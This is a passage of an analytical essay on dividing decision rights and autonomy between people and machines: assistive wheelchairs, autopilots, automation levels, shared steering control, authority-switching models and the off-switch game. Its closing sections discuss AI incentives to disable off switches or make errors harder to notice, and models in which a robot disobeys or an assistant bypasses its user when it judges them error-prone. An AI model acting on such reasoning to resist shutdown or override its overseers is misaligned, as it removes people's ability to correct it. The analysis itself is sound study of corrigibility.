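Bächle's argument has a similar gap. He separates self-sufficiency, an entity's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. No person or machine has either completely, and he concludes that autonomy must describe the system of relations between them. But a person with a machine still needs electricity, roads and spare parts, so if incomplete independence rules out autonomy for individuals, it rules it out for the pair too. It is simpler to say that individuals have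 limited autonomy, which is compatible with the premise that none has complete independence.

Collins, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy*, argue that autonomous teams of humans and robots require interdependence. That may well be true, but interdependence is not enough to make a team autonomous, since the members of a chain gang also depend on one another. To govern themselves jointly, a team's members would also need some say over its purpose.

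Relational theories may count against distributing autonomy between people and machines, even though they were supposed to allow it. On Battaglia's account, autonomy requires mutual recognition, in which each party sees the other as someone who can make legitimate claims and demand reasons. Machines have trouble meeting this condition. A wheelchair's software can detect that its user has pushed the joystick, but it doesn't recognise the user as someone entitled to an explanation.

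### Who revises the course?

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and Kropp and Renner (2026) give a detailed example in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*. Kropp, a sociologist, and Renner, a child psychiatrist, use the term "co-agency" for the way people and machines jointly produce responsible action, where both show purposeful as well as determined behaviour. Their example is a boy called Noah, a composite drawn from two research projects.

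Noah learned to wash his hands carefully during the COVID-19 pandemic. Over several years the habit became a compulsion that damaged his skin and imposed strict rules on his family. In therapy he is offered a wristband that measures skin conductance and variations in heart rate. When his stress rises, the wristband gently prompts him, and he can use the mental techniques he has learned for resisting the urge.

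Noah's washing has become almost automatic, while the wristband may adjust its own thresholds as it gathers data, so the example doesn't fit a simple contrast between free people and mechanical devices. Kropp and Renner therefore say that both human and technical agents have "varying degrees of autonomy". They also argue that some goals emerge only through use of the device. The family learns from the timing of the impulses which situations distress Noah, and this changes the therapy's goals.

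This is good evidence that a machine can help change a group's course, but the people do the revising. If the family began to avoid every situation that set off the wristband, the therapists would object, because avoidance would reinforce Noah's anxiety. The wristband's readings could not settle that disagreement. Kropp and Renner themselves write that people can deliberately change technology, whereas technology cannot change itself. This cannot be literally true of a wristband that adjusts its own thresholds. It is more plausible as a claim about purposes, since the wristband can change when it signals but not the goal of overcoming Noah's compulsion.

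Kropp and Renner also warn that dependence on a device can become heteronomy, or rule by something other than oneself. The wristband might prompt Noah to do a calming exercise while he is playing sport or during an early moment of physical intimacy. He might also learn less about his own feelings. They therefore want users to be able to disregard a device. Their warning makes most sense if the autonomy at stake is Noah's. If it belonged to Noah and the wristband together, a closer connection between them would not obviously be a loss for him.

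Groups can be autonomous. States were described as self-governing long before philosophers applied the idea to individuals, and a state can make laws even though no citizen can do so alone. Those who think autonomy can be distributed can infer that an autonomous whole may have parts that are not autonomous, and that a machine could be one of those parts.

The inference is correct, but it does not show what kind of part the machine is. A housing co-operative might plan its repairs with software. Its members can propose a different plan, object to it and hold one another to the result. They share a standpoint from which to ask what the co-operative should do. Even if the software influenced the budget more than any single member did, the co-operative would still govern itself through its members.

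When one person and one machine share control, it is hard to find a point of view other than the person's. If their commands conflict, a setting that engineers chose in advance determines which takes effect. People also settle disputes by fixed rules, such as giving a chairperson the casting vote, but they can agree to the rule and later withdraw their agreement.

A machine that can discuss aims in words comes closer to taking part in a shared standpoint. Battaglia would still exclude it, arguing that it makes no commitments and cannot answer to others. This is a claim about what accountability requires, so better performance alone would not refute it. For the machines that share control of vehicles and wheelchairs today, the argument supports distributed agency and distributed technical autonomy, but it does not show that the person and the machine jointly have personal autonomy.

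### Supporting autonomy without sharing it

In *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024) argue that machines can support a person's relational autonomy but cannot be partners in the relationships that constitute it. They describe a pregnant woman in a highly conservative community who is considering an abortion and fears rejection if she discusses it with her family. A chatbot could give her information, help her plan her finances and let her reflect on what she wants.

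That does not make the chatbot a friend. Kempt and colleagues argue that it matches her words with patterns from other people's data, has no interests of its own and cannot take blame for bad advice. Their description of how such systems respond dates from 2024 and may need revision as the systems change, but their point about blame depends less on the technology.

They use decision theory to separate support from interference. A decision matrix lists the available actions, the possible states of the world and the value the person places on each outcome. An action's expected value is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by the probability of the corresponding state. In their example, a person chooses health insurance for the next ten years and puts the risk of health problems at 20 per cent. The final column repeats the calculation for a risk of 60 per cent.

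| Choice | Value with health problems | Value without health problems | Expected value at 20% risk | Expected value at 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium insurance | 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Basic insurance | 4 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| No insurance | 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

At a risk of 20 per cent, the person's values favour going without insurance. Suppose a program presents medical evidence that the risk is really 60 per cent. Premium insurance is now the best option by the same values. Kempt and colleagues count the program's help in filling in the matrix as support for autonomy.

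A program could also steer the person towards insurance by removing the option to go without it, or by penalising that choice. Kempt and colleagues distinguish these methods from support because these methods change the decision problem itself. Either approach might benefit the person, so their test is how a machine influences a choice, not whether the choice turns out well.

The test is harder to apply when a machine also supplies the values. Kempt and colleagues warn that a system could profile a person and use the profile to build and solve the matrix for them. The person would then receive a recommendation that fits people of a similar type, and might never notice that one of the numbers was wrong.

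### The powered wheelchair

Suppose a woman with limited control of her hands uses a powered wheelchair. She pushes the joystick towards a doorway, but her hand drifts to the left. Sensors detect the door frame, and the software corrects the chair's path so that she passes through. She chose the destination and can change it at any moment. The correction serves her goal and gives her an option she might not have had with an ordinary powered chair.

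In the next room she wants to pull up close to a table where her friends are eating. The software treats the table as an obstacle and stops the chair half a metre short. The manufacturer, or perhaps the technician who set up the chair, decided that it should keep that distance. If only the technician can change the setting, she lacks the decision right that matters most to her at that moment.

By Kempt and colleagues' test, the same safety function supports her autonomy at the door and restricts it at the table. Stopping the chair at the table removes an option, while a vibration in the joystick to warn her would inform her decision. If she could reduce the distance herself, she could join her friends and still have the benefit at the door.

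She may come to experience the chair as part of her body, so that a good correction feels like regaining her own balance. That would be a reason to say that her autonomy extends to the chair, but it would not mean that the chair shares that autonomy with her. The episode at the table would probably also end her feeling that the chair is part of her body.

### The pilot and the autopilot

An airline pilot selects an altitude and heading for the autopilot to hold. The airline chose the destination, but the pilot can adopt that goal as part of the job, divert to another airport if a passenger falls ill, or refuse to take off. The autopilot holds the selected altitude and heading and cannot reject the flight. If it disconnects after a sensor failure, it does so because its designers specified that response.

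The pilot and the autopilot share the flying, and together they have considerable technical autonomy. The pilot, the airline and, to some extent, air traffic control have the power to revise the goal. A pilot needs ability as well as authority to use that power. Kropp and Renner point out that pilots practise landing without the autopilot in simulators, and recommend that users of other complex systems also stay able to decide and act independently. A pilot who could no longer land by hand would still have the right to disconnect the autopilot, but doing so would be sensible less often.

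### The driver who always accepts

Buijsman and colleagues (2025) treat cars that do most of the driving as a continuous form of decision support, in which the driver is expected to watch for failures. Suppose such a car also suggests routes, speeds and overtaking manoeuvres, and its driver has accepted every suggestion for a year. This record doesn't show whether the driver has lost any personal autonomy, even though it looks like a complete transfer of control over the journey.

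One driver might have checked the software's suggestions for a month, found them good and decided to stop thinking about routes. This driver would still refuse a suggestion that made them late to collect a child from school. Another might accept suggestions out of habit, without knowing what the software optimises or noticing when the result no longer suits them. The two drivers have identical records, but they would respond differently if they had a reason to refuse. Fischer and Ravizza's first condition, applied to the driver, concerns that response.

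The first driver's journey still serves the driver's own goals, which the driver can change by declining a suggestion or choosing another setting. The second driver has the same buttons but is unlikely to use them. If the manufacturer then updates the software to favour roads that pass its own charging stations, the first driver may notice the longer journeys and object, but the second will follow the new routes. The manufacturer will then have changed the second car's course, though neither the driver nor the car decided to change it.

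## Ways to divide decision rights between a person and a machine

A driver who has accepted every route suggestion can still refuse the next one, because the car only advises. Other machines wait for approval, act unless someone stops them, or act without asking. These arrangements give the person different decision rights, and the differences matter most when the person disagrees with the machine or doesn't respond.

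### From suggesting to acting without asking

In the 1970s, engineers were developing remotely controlled arms and vehicles for seabed work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate such machines at different degrees of automation, and is best known for its ten-level scale of automation. The table gives the levels in the form that later writers usually cite, and adds what happens at each level if the person does nothing.

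| Level | What the machine does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Lists the options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The machine acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The machine acts |
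| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The machine acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects to | The machine acts |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The machine acts |

Suppose a car proposes to pull out and pass a slow lorry. At both level 5 and level 6, it pulls out if the driver says yes and stays behind the lorry if the driver says no in time. The levels differ only if the driver doesn't respond, in which case the car stays behind the lorry at level 5 and pulls out at level 6.

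A driver who doesn't respond may agree, may still be checking the mirror, or may be asleep. Level 5 treats silence as refusal, and level 6 treats it as consent. Which is better depends on which mistake does more harm. If the car is behind a slow lorry, waiting for approval is sensible because staying there only loses a little time. If the lorry has stopped and the car is closing on it fast, the car may crash if it waits for approval before braking. A veto also has to leave enough time for the person to use it, and two seconds is hardly enough for a driver who is reading.

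Sheridan's scale covers one decision at a time and assumes that the person loses whatever control the machine gains, so it has no obvious place for a lane-keeping assistant that steers together with the driver. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels. Rothfuß (2022) recounts in *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making* that later researchers assigned separate levels of automation to acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A car might therefore monitor traffic on its own but wait for the driver's approval before overtaking.

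### Leading, following and negotiating

Most systems that let people and machines decide together make the person the leader, whose choice prevails in a conflict. A few give the machine the higher authority, and Rothfuß cites electronic stability control as an example. In either arrangement, the follower's knowledge can go unused. A driver who leads may ignore a radio message the car has received about traffic ahead. If the car leads and dirt blocks its sensors, the driver may have the better view.

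Rothfuß proposes giving both parties equal authority over such choices and having them negotiate. In one of his models, the two sides exchange offers and gradually make concessions. In another, a "war of attrition", each side holds out until giving way becomes the better option. He tested automation based on these models with a simulated search-and-rescue robot and in a driving simulator, and reports first evidence that equal authority can improve both performance and people's experience of the cooperation. The person can still switch the machine off, so the equality applies only while they cooperate. Negotiation also takes time, so it is better suited to choosing a road at the next junction than to avoiding a child who runs into the street.

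### Matching rights to ability and responsibility

The research on cooperative driving that separates authority, ability, control and responsibility also sets conditions on how they should fit together. For each part of a task, a party's responsibility should be no greater than its authority, and its authority no greater than its ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody can measure the three on a common scale, so the inequality is shorthand. People should not have to answer for what they had no permission to control, and should not have permission to control what they can't. Two further conditions concern control itself: whoever exercises it should have both the authority and the ability to do so, and whoever has more control should carry more of the responsibility. Each condition is easy to break:

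- **Responsibility without authority:** A shuttle company blames its attendant for a collision, although it had forbidden the attendant to touch the controls.
- **Authority without ability:** A driver who has just looked up from a book may cancel an emergency stop before seeing what the car is braking for.
- **Responsibility without ability:** A court blames a driver for failing to correct a sudden swerve. The driver was free to steer throughout, but the car left the road before anyone could have reacted.
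- **Control without authority:** A fault causes a lane-keeping assistant to go on steering after the driver has switched it off.
- **Responsibility that does not follow control:** The software drives the whole journey, but the driver keeps all the responsibility for it.

Designers sometimes deliberately break the condition that a person's authority should not exceed their ability. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, the software could take control in an emergency that left the driver too little time to react. The designers still let the driver take control back, because the law at the time required that drivers could always override such an intervention.

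The conditions allow a party to have less authority than ability. Suppose a car could brake in time for a pedestrian, but its designers gave it neither the authority nor the responsibility to do so. This design satisfies the inequality even though the car hits the pedestrian. The conditions also do not specify which party should have the right to do something when both are able to do it.

### Averaging two commands

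If both parties act at once, the designers need a rule for combining their commands. A common one is linear blending, which takes a weighted average:

u = (1 − a)·u_human + a·u_machine

Here u is the command sent to the motors or wheels, and a is the machine's share of control, from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the machine does). *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) describes a robot that gives its operator and its obstacle-avoidance software equal weight, with a set to 0.5 by rule of thumb.

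Averaging works well when the commands differ only in size. If a driver steers 10 degrees left around an obstacle and the machine steers 6 degrees left, equal weights produce 8 degrees left, and the car passes on the side that both chose. But if the driver steers 10 degrees left and the machine steers 10 degrees right, the average is zero, and the car drives straight into an obstacle that either command alone would have avoided.

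Changing the weights may not be enough. For these two commands, the formula reduces to u = 20a − 10. If the car needs at least 6 degrees of steering to clear the obstacle on either side, it crashes at every value of a between 0.2 and 0.8. It avoids the obstacle only if one party has at least four fifths of the control, leaving the other little influence.

*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) reports a proof that linear blending can turn a safe command from the person and a safe command from the machine into a collision, even among stationary obstacles. It warns that it can be very hard to predict when this will happen. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes an automated search for situations in which a robot arm hits an obstacle on the way to its goal. The search found collisions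 even with a nearly optimal human operator, because the operator's and the robot's commands sometimes pointed to opposite sides of the obstacle.

Some commands cannot be averaged. If a person presses "up" and the software selects "right" on a robot that can only move in those directions, no command lies between them. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) handles this by treating both commands as probabilities, so that with equal weights the robot would go up half the time and right half the time. This always gives the robot a valid command, but chance determines whether it follows the person's.

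### Switching, guarding and looking for a compromise

Switching, the method of traded control, avoids averaging the two commands because it allows a to be only 0 or 1. The car in the example then goes left or right, never straight on. Designers must still specify whose command takes priority, and a simple rule can fail badly. Trautman describes a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly believes the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. If touching the wheel always gives the driver full control, the car may leave a safe path for a dangerous one.

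A collision guard ignores any human command that the software rates as unsafe. It would protect this driver, but it would obstruct another driver who is trying to merge into heavy traffic and has made eye contact with someone willing to let them in. The software cannot find a safe enough gap, so it rejects the command and the car stays where it is. With a guard, the machine holds the decision right whenever it and the driver disagree about whether a command is safe, even when the driver is correct.

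Other designs give the person and the machine unequal rights to switch control. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) presents a model in which the machine can take control only if the person also asks it to, whereas the person can try to take control at any time. The model attaches a cost to each attempt, so that both sides can calculate when a switch is worthwhile.

Trautman's remedy is to have the software consider several possible paths each for the person, the machine and the surrounding traffic, then choose the most probable combination given the sensor data and the person's actions. In the obstacle example, the machine's highest-rated path may be on the right, with a slightly slower one on the left. Because the driver is clearly steering left, the software takes the left-hand path and helps the driver follow it.

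This is a better answer to the example than any value of a, because the machine lets the driver choose the side and still contributes to safety. But it works only as well as the software's model of the driver and the road. If the model gives a path no chance of being safe, the software won't choose it, however firmly the driver steers. Trautman uses thought experiments to argue for the method in driving. They show how it should behave, but not how often real drivers would agree with it.

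### Feeling each other's force on the wheel

In haptic shared control, the driver and the machine both apply force to the same steering wheel, and each can respond to the other's force. If the driver steers left while the machine steers right, the driver feels the wheel pull right and can give way or push harder. In ordinary blending, the software combines the two commands without the driver feeling it. Haptic control therefore makes the disagreement noticeable, often while the driver still has time to settle it. It does not remove the danger of averaging, because equal and opposite forces would still hold the wheel straight.

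The machine can also increase its force in stages. In Flemisch and colleagues' simulator, when the car began to leave its lane, the automation first sent a single tick through the driver's control stick, then a warning vibration, and finally a force that steered the car back. People may disagree about how strong such forces should be. One of the ten participants had so much trouble with the automation's authority in the mode with stronger forces that it raised the group's average frustration score.

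*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared haptic shared control with traded control. In the haptic mode, the driver and the software steered together throughout. In the traded mode, a light turning force on the wheel cut the software's steering to zero, and the software regained control gradually after the driver had eased off for more than a second. The 24 participants overtook slower traffic on a simulated two-way road. In every automated run, the software failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene.

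Drivers reacted sooner, used less peak force and kept a larger margin before a possible collision with haptic control than in the traded mode. The researchers found no evidence that haptic control reduced how much the driver's and the software's forces opposed each other. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, because they identified the driver's response differently in each mode. They also deliberately used simple versions of both systems, without the warnings a real car might give, and recruited only people aged 23 to 36 from one university. They treat the results as preliminary.

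Drivers' comments help explain why the strength of the force matters. Some valued being able to override the car easily, while others felt in both modes that the wheel was taking control away from them. The more the two forces opposed each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. A well-tuned wheel can therefore make drivers feel understood even when the software follows a fixed path and takes no account of their intentions, as it did here.

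### Changing the machine's share with the situation

A fixed share is unlikely to suit both an empty road and a crowded one. Adaptive allocation changes the machine's share as conditions change, for example when the driver's workload rises or a collision becomes more likely. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) applies this idea to a car moving into a gap between two others. The software estimates whether the driver finds the task easy or hard, adjusts its help accordingly, and adds its own acceleration or braking to the driver's.

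In one simulated lane change, a driver without help took 7.51 seconds. With full assistance, the change took 4.59 seconds, the car disturbed the traffic behind it less, and the machine supplied about 76 per cent of the combined control effort. Wu and colleagues then built a "minimal intervention" controller, which penalises the machine's control effort. With a moderate penalty, the lane change took about six seconds. At the heaviest penalty they tried, the machine's share fell below 43 per cent, but the car disturbed the traffic behind it more than with full assistance and might not finish the lane change within the 20-second simulation.

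The researchers describe the smaller share as preserving the driver's authority, which is true of effort but not necessarily of decision rights. Adding the machine's commands to the driver's never scales down the driver's input, but the machine can cancel that input by doing the opposite, and under full assistance its strongest inputs did oppose the driver's. All the drivers were mathematical models fitted to traffic data, so the simulations cannot show whether real people would notice or accept being counteracted.

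Adapting the share can also bring back the problem with averaging. If the software in the obstacle example raises *a* smoothly from 0.1 to 0.9, *a* passes through every value that sends the car into the obstacle. The driver and the machine need to settle which side to pass on before the software changes how much each of them steers.

### Different rights for different decisions

Passing on the left or on the right is a choice between manoeuvres, and there is no useful manoeuvre halfway between them. Once the side is settled, how sharply to steer is a matter of degree, and averaging can work. Rothfuß likewise separates deciding on a manoeuvre from jointly following a path, and finds that most current cooperative systems do only the latter. It makes sense to assign rights separately for each type of decision, for example like this:

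| Decision | Time usually available | A possible division |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Minutes or hours | The machine suggests and the person decides |
| Manoeuvre, such as overtaking | Several seconds | The machine proposes and waits for approval |
| Moment-to-moment steering | Fractions of a second | Both steer, and the driver can push through the machine's force |
| Emergency stop | Often a second or less | Either can start one |

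One person may hold some of these rights and not others because the decisions require different knowledge and abilities. The choice of destination depends on what the traveller wants to do there, and a passenger who has never learned to drive knows this better than any machine. Steering requires skill, quick reactions and an up-to-date view of the road, which the same passenger may lack.

Decision rights can also be divided by how much delay each decision can tolerate. In one of Trautman's examples, a remote operator sees that a passage between obstacles is about to close and directs a robot to the right, but the message arrives a second late. By then it may be useless as a steering command, but it is still good advice about which route to take. An operator with a slow connection could therefore keep the right to choose the route and leave the steering to the robot.

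More people can hold the right to start an emergency stop, because they only need to recognise a danger, not find a way round it. Driving instructors often have their own brake pedal but no second steering wheel. However, stopping isn't always safe, particularly in a fast lane. The right to start a stop need not include the right to cancel it or to control what happens next. On a manipulator arm that MIT researchers were developing in the late 1970s, a stop button halted everything until the operator gave another signal. To move the arm directly, the operator pulled on the control stick instead.

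Whoever controls one decision can also determine another. In the experiment by George and colleagues, the software held the car at 50 kilometres an hour while the other traffic moved at 40. The drivers could steer but could not use the pedals to slow down and stay behind, so they had to overtake. One driver said that having no influence over speed was one reason for feeling less in control. In Wu and colleagues' design, the driver and the machine instead share control of the speed, while a planner chooses the gap and when to enter it. The driver could therefore brake or accelerate but would have no say over which vehicle to follow.

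## When an override is worth making and when a machine should obey it

A driver may have the right to override a car and still make things worse by doing so. Decision rights determine whose command takes effect, but not when a person should use them or whether a machine has reason to respect them. Flip-Team, a mathematical model of traded control, calculates when the benefits of changing control outweigh the drawbacks. The off-switch game, another mathematical model, calculates when a machine that could block its own off switch does better by not blocking it.

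### The costs and savings of taking over

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, developed Flip-Team from their earlier work on switching control. The person and the machine want the same result. Time runs in short steps, and at each step either party can stay idle or act to change who is in control. When the machine is in control, four quantities determine whether a change is worthwhile:

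- **D** is the expected future cost that the team saves if the person controls the system instead of the machine. Costs include errors, such as straying from a path, and effort. D is negative if the machine would do better.
- **h** is the person's cost of taking over, such as the effort of shifting attention.
- **a** is the machine's cost of asking for a handover.
- **p** is the chance that an override takes place when the machine has not asked for one.

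D has to account for everything that may follow, including later changes of control, so the calculation works backwards from the last step of the task. This gives each combination of choices an expected saving compared with leaving the machine in control.

| Person | Machine | Result | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Idle | The machine stays in control | 0 |
| Idle | Asks | The machine stays in control | −a |
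| Overrides | Idle | The person gains control with probability p | pD − h |
| Takes over | Asks | The person gains control for certain | D − h − a |

An override is better than doing nothing if its expected benefit, pD, is greater than h, so p must exceed h/D. Suppose D is 10, h is 3 and a is 8. The break-even value of p is then 0.3. An override produces an expected net gain of 5 if p is 0.8 and an expected net loss of 1 if p is 0.2. An agreed handover produces a net loss of 1 whatever the value of p, because it saves 10 but uses up h + a, which is 11.

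The result changes if asking is only a small burden. When a is 2, an agreed handover saves 5, and an override does better only if p is above 0.8. A takeover request is therefore most useful when the person is unlikely to gain control without one.

Control returns to the machine only if both parties agree, and the return is worthwhile only if the machine would save more than h + a. In the original example, a person who took over with an advantage of 10 should keep control until the machine has an advantage of more than 11. This gap makes the two less likely to pass control back and forth.

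### An error in the published rule

The best choice follows directly from the table, but the rule in Banik and Hovakimyan's theorem does not always agree with it. Their rule is to leave the machine in control when D is below h/p, override it when D is between h/p and a/(1 − p), and hand over control in all other cases.

This is correct when h/p is the smaller of the two thresholds. When a/(1 − p) is smaller, following the theorem can leave the machine in control even though a handover would be worthwhile. With h at 3, a at 8 and p at 0.1, the theorem keeps the machine in control until D reaches h/p, which is 30, but a handover is worthwhile once D exceeds 11. If D were 20, following the theorem would mean losing a saving of 9.

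The error comes from the proof, which Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) set out in a companion paper, *Flip-Team*. They show that leaving the machine in control is better than an override when D is below h/p, but they never compare it with a handover, which can be better than both. The table gives this rule instead:

- If p is at least h/(h + a), leave the machine in control while D is below h/p, override while D is between h/p and a/(1 − p), and hand over above that.
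- If p is less than h/(h + a), leave the machine in control until D exceeds h + a, then hand over. An override is never the best choice.

Banik and Hovakimyan also derive the threshold h/(h + a), and this part of their analysis is sound. The threshold is about 0.27 in the example and 0.5 when h and a are equal.

### What p measures

The two papers define p differently. In the first, p is the likelihood that the person uses their override authority, and depends on trust, workload and how critical the task is. In the companion paper, p is the likelihood that an attempted override succeeds, and depends on factors such as delay in the controls.

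The threshold of 0.3 suits unreliable controls better than inattentive people, because the model subtracts h in full whether or not control changes hands. That makes sense for a driver who pulls at an unresponsive wheel and has already made the effort, but not for one who never reaches for the wheel. If h applies only when the person acts, the expected saving is p(D − h), or 7p in the example. This is positive for any p above zero, so the threshold disappears.

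Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating p by counting. If an operator had the chance to override at a certain point in 20 runs of a task and did so in six, the estimate is 0.3. They suggest alerting the operator when the estimate falls below the threshold, and they treat a persistently high estimate as a possible sign of too many interventions. But an operator may rarely override because the machine rarely gives cause to, so the count cannot show what the same operator would do if the machine failed. Banik and Hovakimyan leave calibrating p on real operators to future work.

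### A three-second descent

The researchers tested the model on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to descend to a target height in 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. A second controller, which corrected errors faster but carried a higher penalty, represented the person. With h at 0.3 and a at 0.2, an override could be the best choice only if p was at least 0.6. They set p at 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the rest, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs with different starting positions and speeds.

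| Strategy | Total cost | Average changes of control | Time under "human" control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Person always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Person in control whenever the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6 per cent lower than when the person kept control and 11 per cent lower than when the machine did. Banik and Hovakimyan give these savings as 35 and 47 per cent in their conclusion, which contradicts their results. They also describe continuous overriding as the best policy early in the descent, but p was 0.3 then, and their threshold rules out continuous overriding at that value.

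The simple rule of giving the person control whenever the error was large did worst, which Banik and Hovakimyan attribute to unnecessary switching. This is a plausible reason not to take over just because the machine is doing badly at that moment, since it may already be correcting itself. However, control in the simulation passed between two computer programs nearly twice in three seconds, so the result is little evidence of what a person could do.

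A simulation in the companion paper had a car hold its lane at 15 metres per second. The upper bound on cost was 270.2 for the machine alone, 222.5 for the simulated person alone and 219.8 for Flip-Team. Almost all the improvement over the machine came from letting the simulated person drive, and Flip-Team's switching reduced the bound by only about another 1 per cent.

### The off-switch game

Flip-Team assumes that p depends on the person or the controls and that the machine does nothing to change it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) disputes this for capable AI systems, arguing that they have a standing incentive to make people less inclined to override them. For example, a system that achieves less when people interrupt it could gain by making its errors harder to notice.

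*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this incentive in a very simple setting. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. The paper examines what kind of goal would remove that reason.

In their game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off.

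Suppose the robot calculates that an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, the expected values are:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring to the person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the person stops the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to someone who judges perfectly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot considers both benefit and harm possible. The benefit comes from what the person knows. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whether its action would help or do harm, the robot would gain nothing by staying exposed to the lightning.

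### Deferring to people who make mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The value of deferring becomes:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Deferring is worth more than 2 only if the person's error rate, e, is below 0.4. If the person is wrong 45 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 1.5, and the robot serves them better by ignoring them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

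If q, the probability that the robot's proposal is good, is at least one half and the stakes are equal on both sides, the same calculation shows that deferring beats acting only when the person's chance of error, e, is less than 1 − q. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of its proposal will defer only to someone who errs less than 5 per cent of the time.

This makes overconfidence dangerous. If the robot is 95 per cent sure its action is right but the true probability is 60 per cent, it will ignore a person who errs one time in ten. It will then average 2, when it could have averaged 5 by obeying. Designers could make the robot less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, especially if it has more actions to choose from.

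*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates a person's preferences from what the person communicates. If the person is prone to error, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

A constant error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the probability that the person lets an action worth U proceed is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 10, the person wrongly allows an action worth −10 about 27 per cent of the time, but an action worth −30 only about 5 per cent. People may well be more careful when more is at stake and they have time to think, but in a road emergency the stakes are high and time is short, so this pattern could easily reverse.

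### Should robots be obedient?

An off switch gives the person only one command. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) considered a robot that receives a series of orders and can follow each one or do something else. The robot does not know the person's preferences at first, but it can learn about them from the orders.

One study compared a robot that follows every order with one that works out what the person probably wants and does that. If the person always gives the best order, the ideal robot always obeys. If the person sometimes errs, a robot with an accurate model of the person can do better by occasionally disobeying, because it can correct mistakes that an obedient robot would carry out. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain this way, but it learns more slowly because the person's orders are weaker evidence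 of what they want.

That argument depends on the robot's model being right. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models omitted some of the things the person cared about. These robots disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models included things the person didn't care about obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the robot that followed every order.

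The first kind of failure could arise when a wheelchair user wants to join her friends at a table. If the software's model covers speed, comfort and distance from obstacles but not the wish for company, it can't account for why she keeps steering toward the table. It may treat a good command as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for such gaps in a robot's model. The robot obeys a first batch of orders, ten in their simulation, and then checks how many it would have followed if free to choose. If it would have rejected many of them, its model probably lacks something important, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulation, this improved the results of robots with incomplete models without worsening the results of those with complete models.

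"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The paper's examples suggest that who gives the order also matters. A car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident.

### When person and machine see different things

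In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. On the motorway, the car had a radar signal that the driver lacked, and the driver had noticed the van behind. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cases like this. It proves that if both parties want the same result and act rationally, a party that knows everything relevant that the other knows can safely decide alone. The difficult cases are those in which each knows something relevant that the other doesn't.

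In one example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
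| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person learns nothing about the code from its request. The person then does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. The person can then infer from a request that the code is newer, and the average payoff rises to 1.75. The assistant then bypasses the person half the time, even though both are rational and want the same thing.

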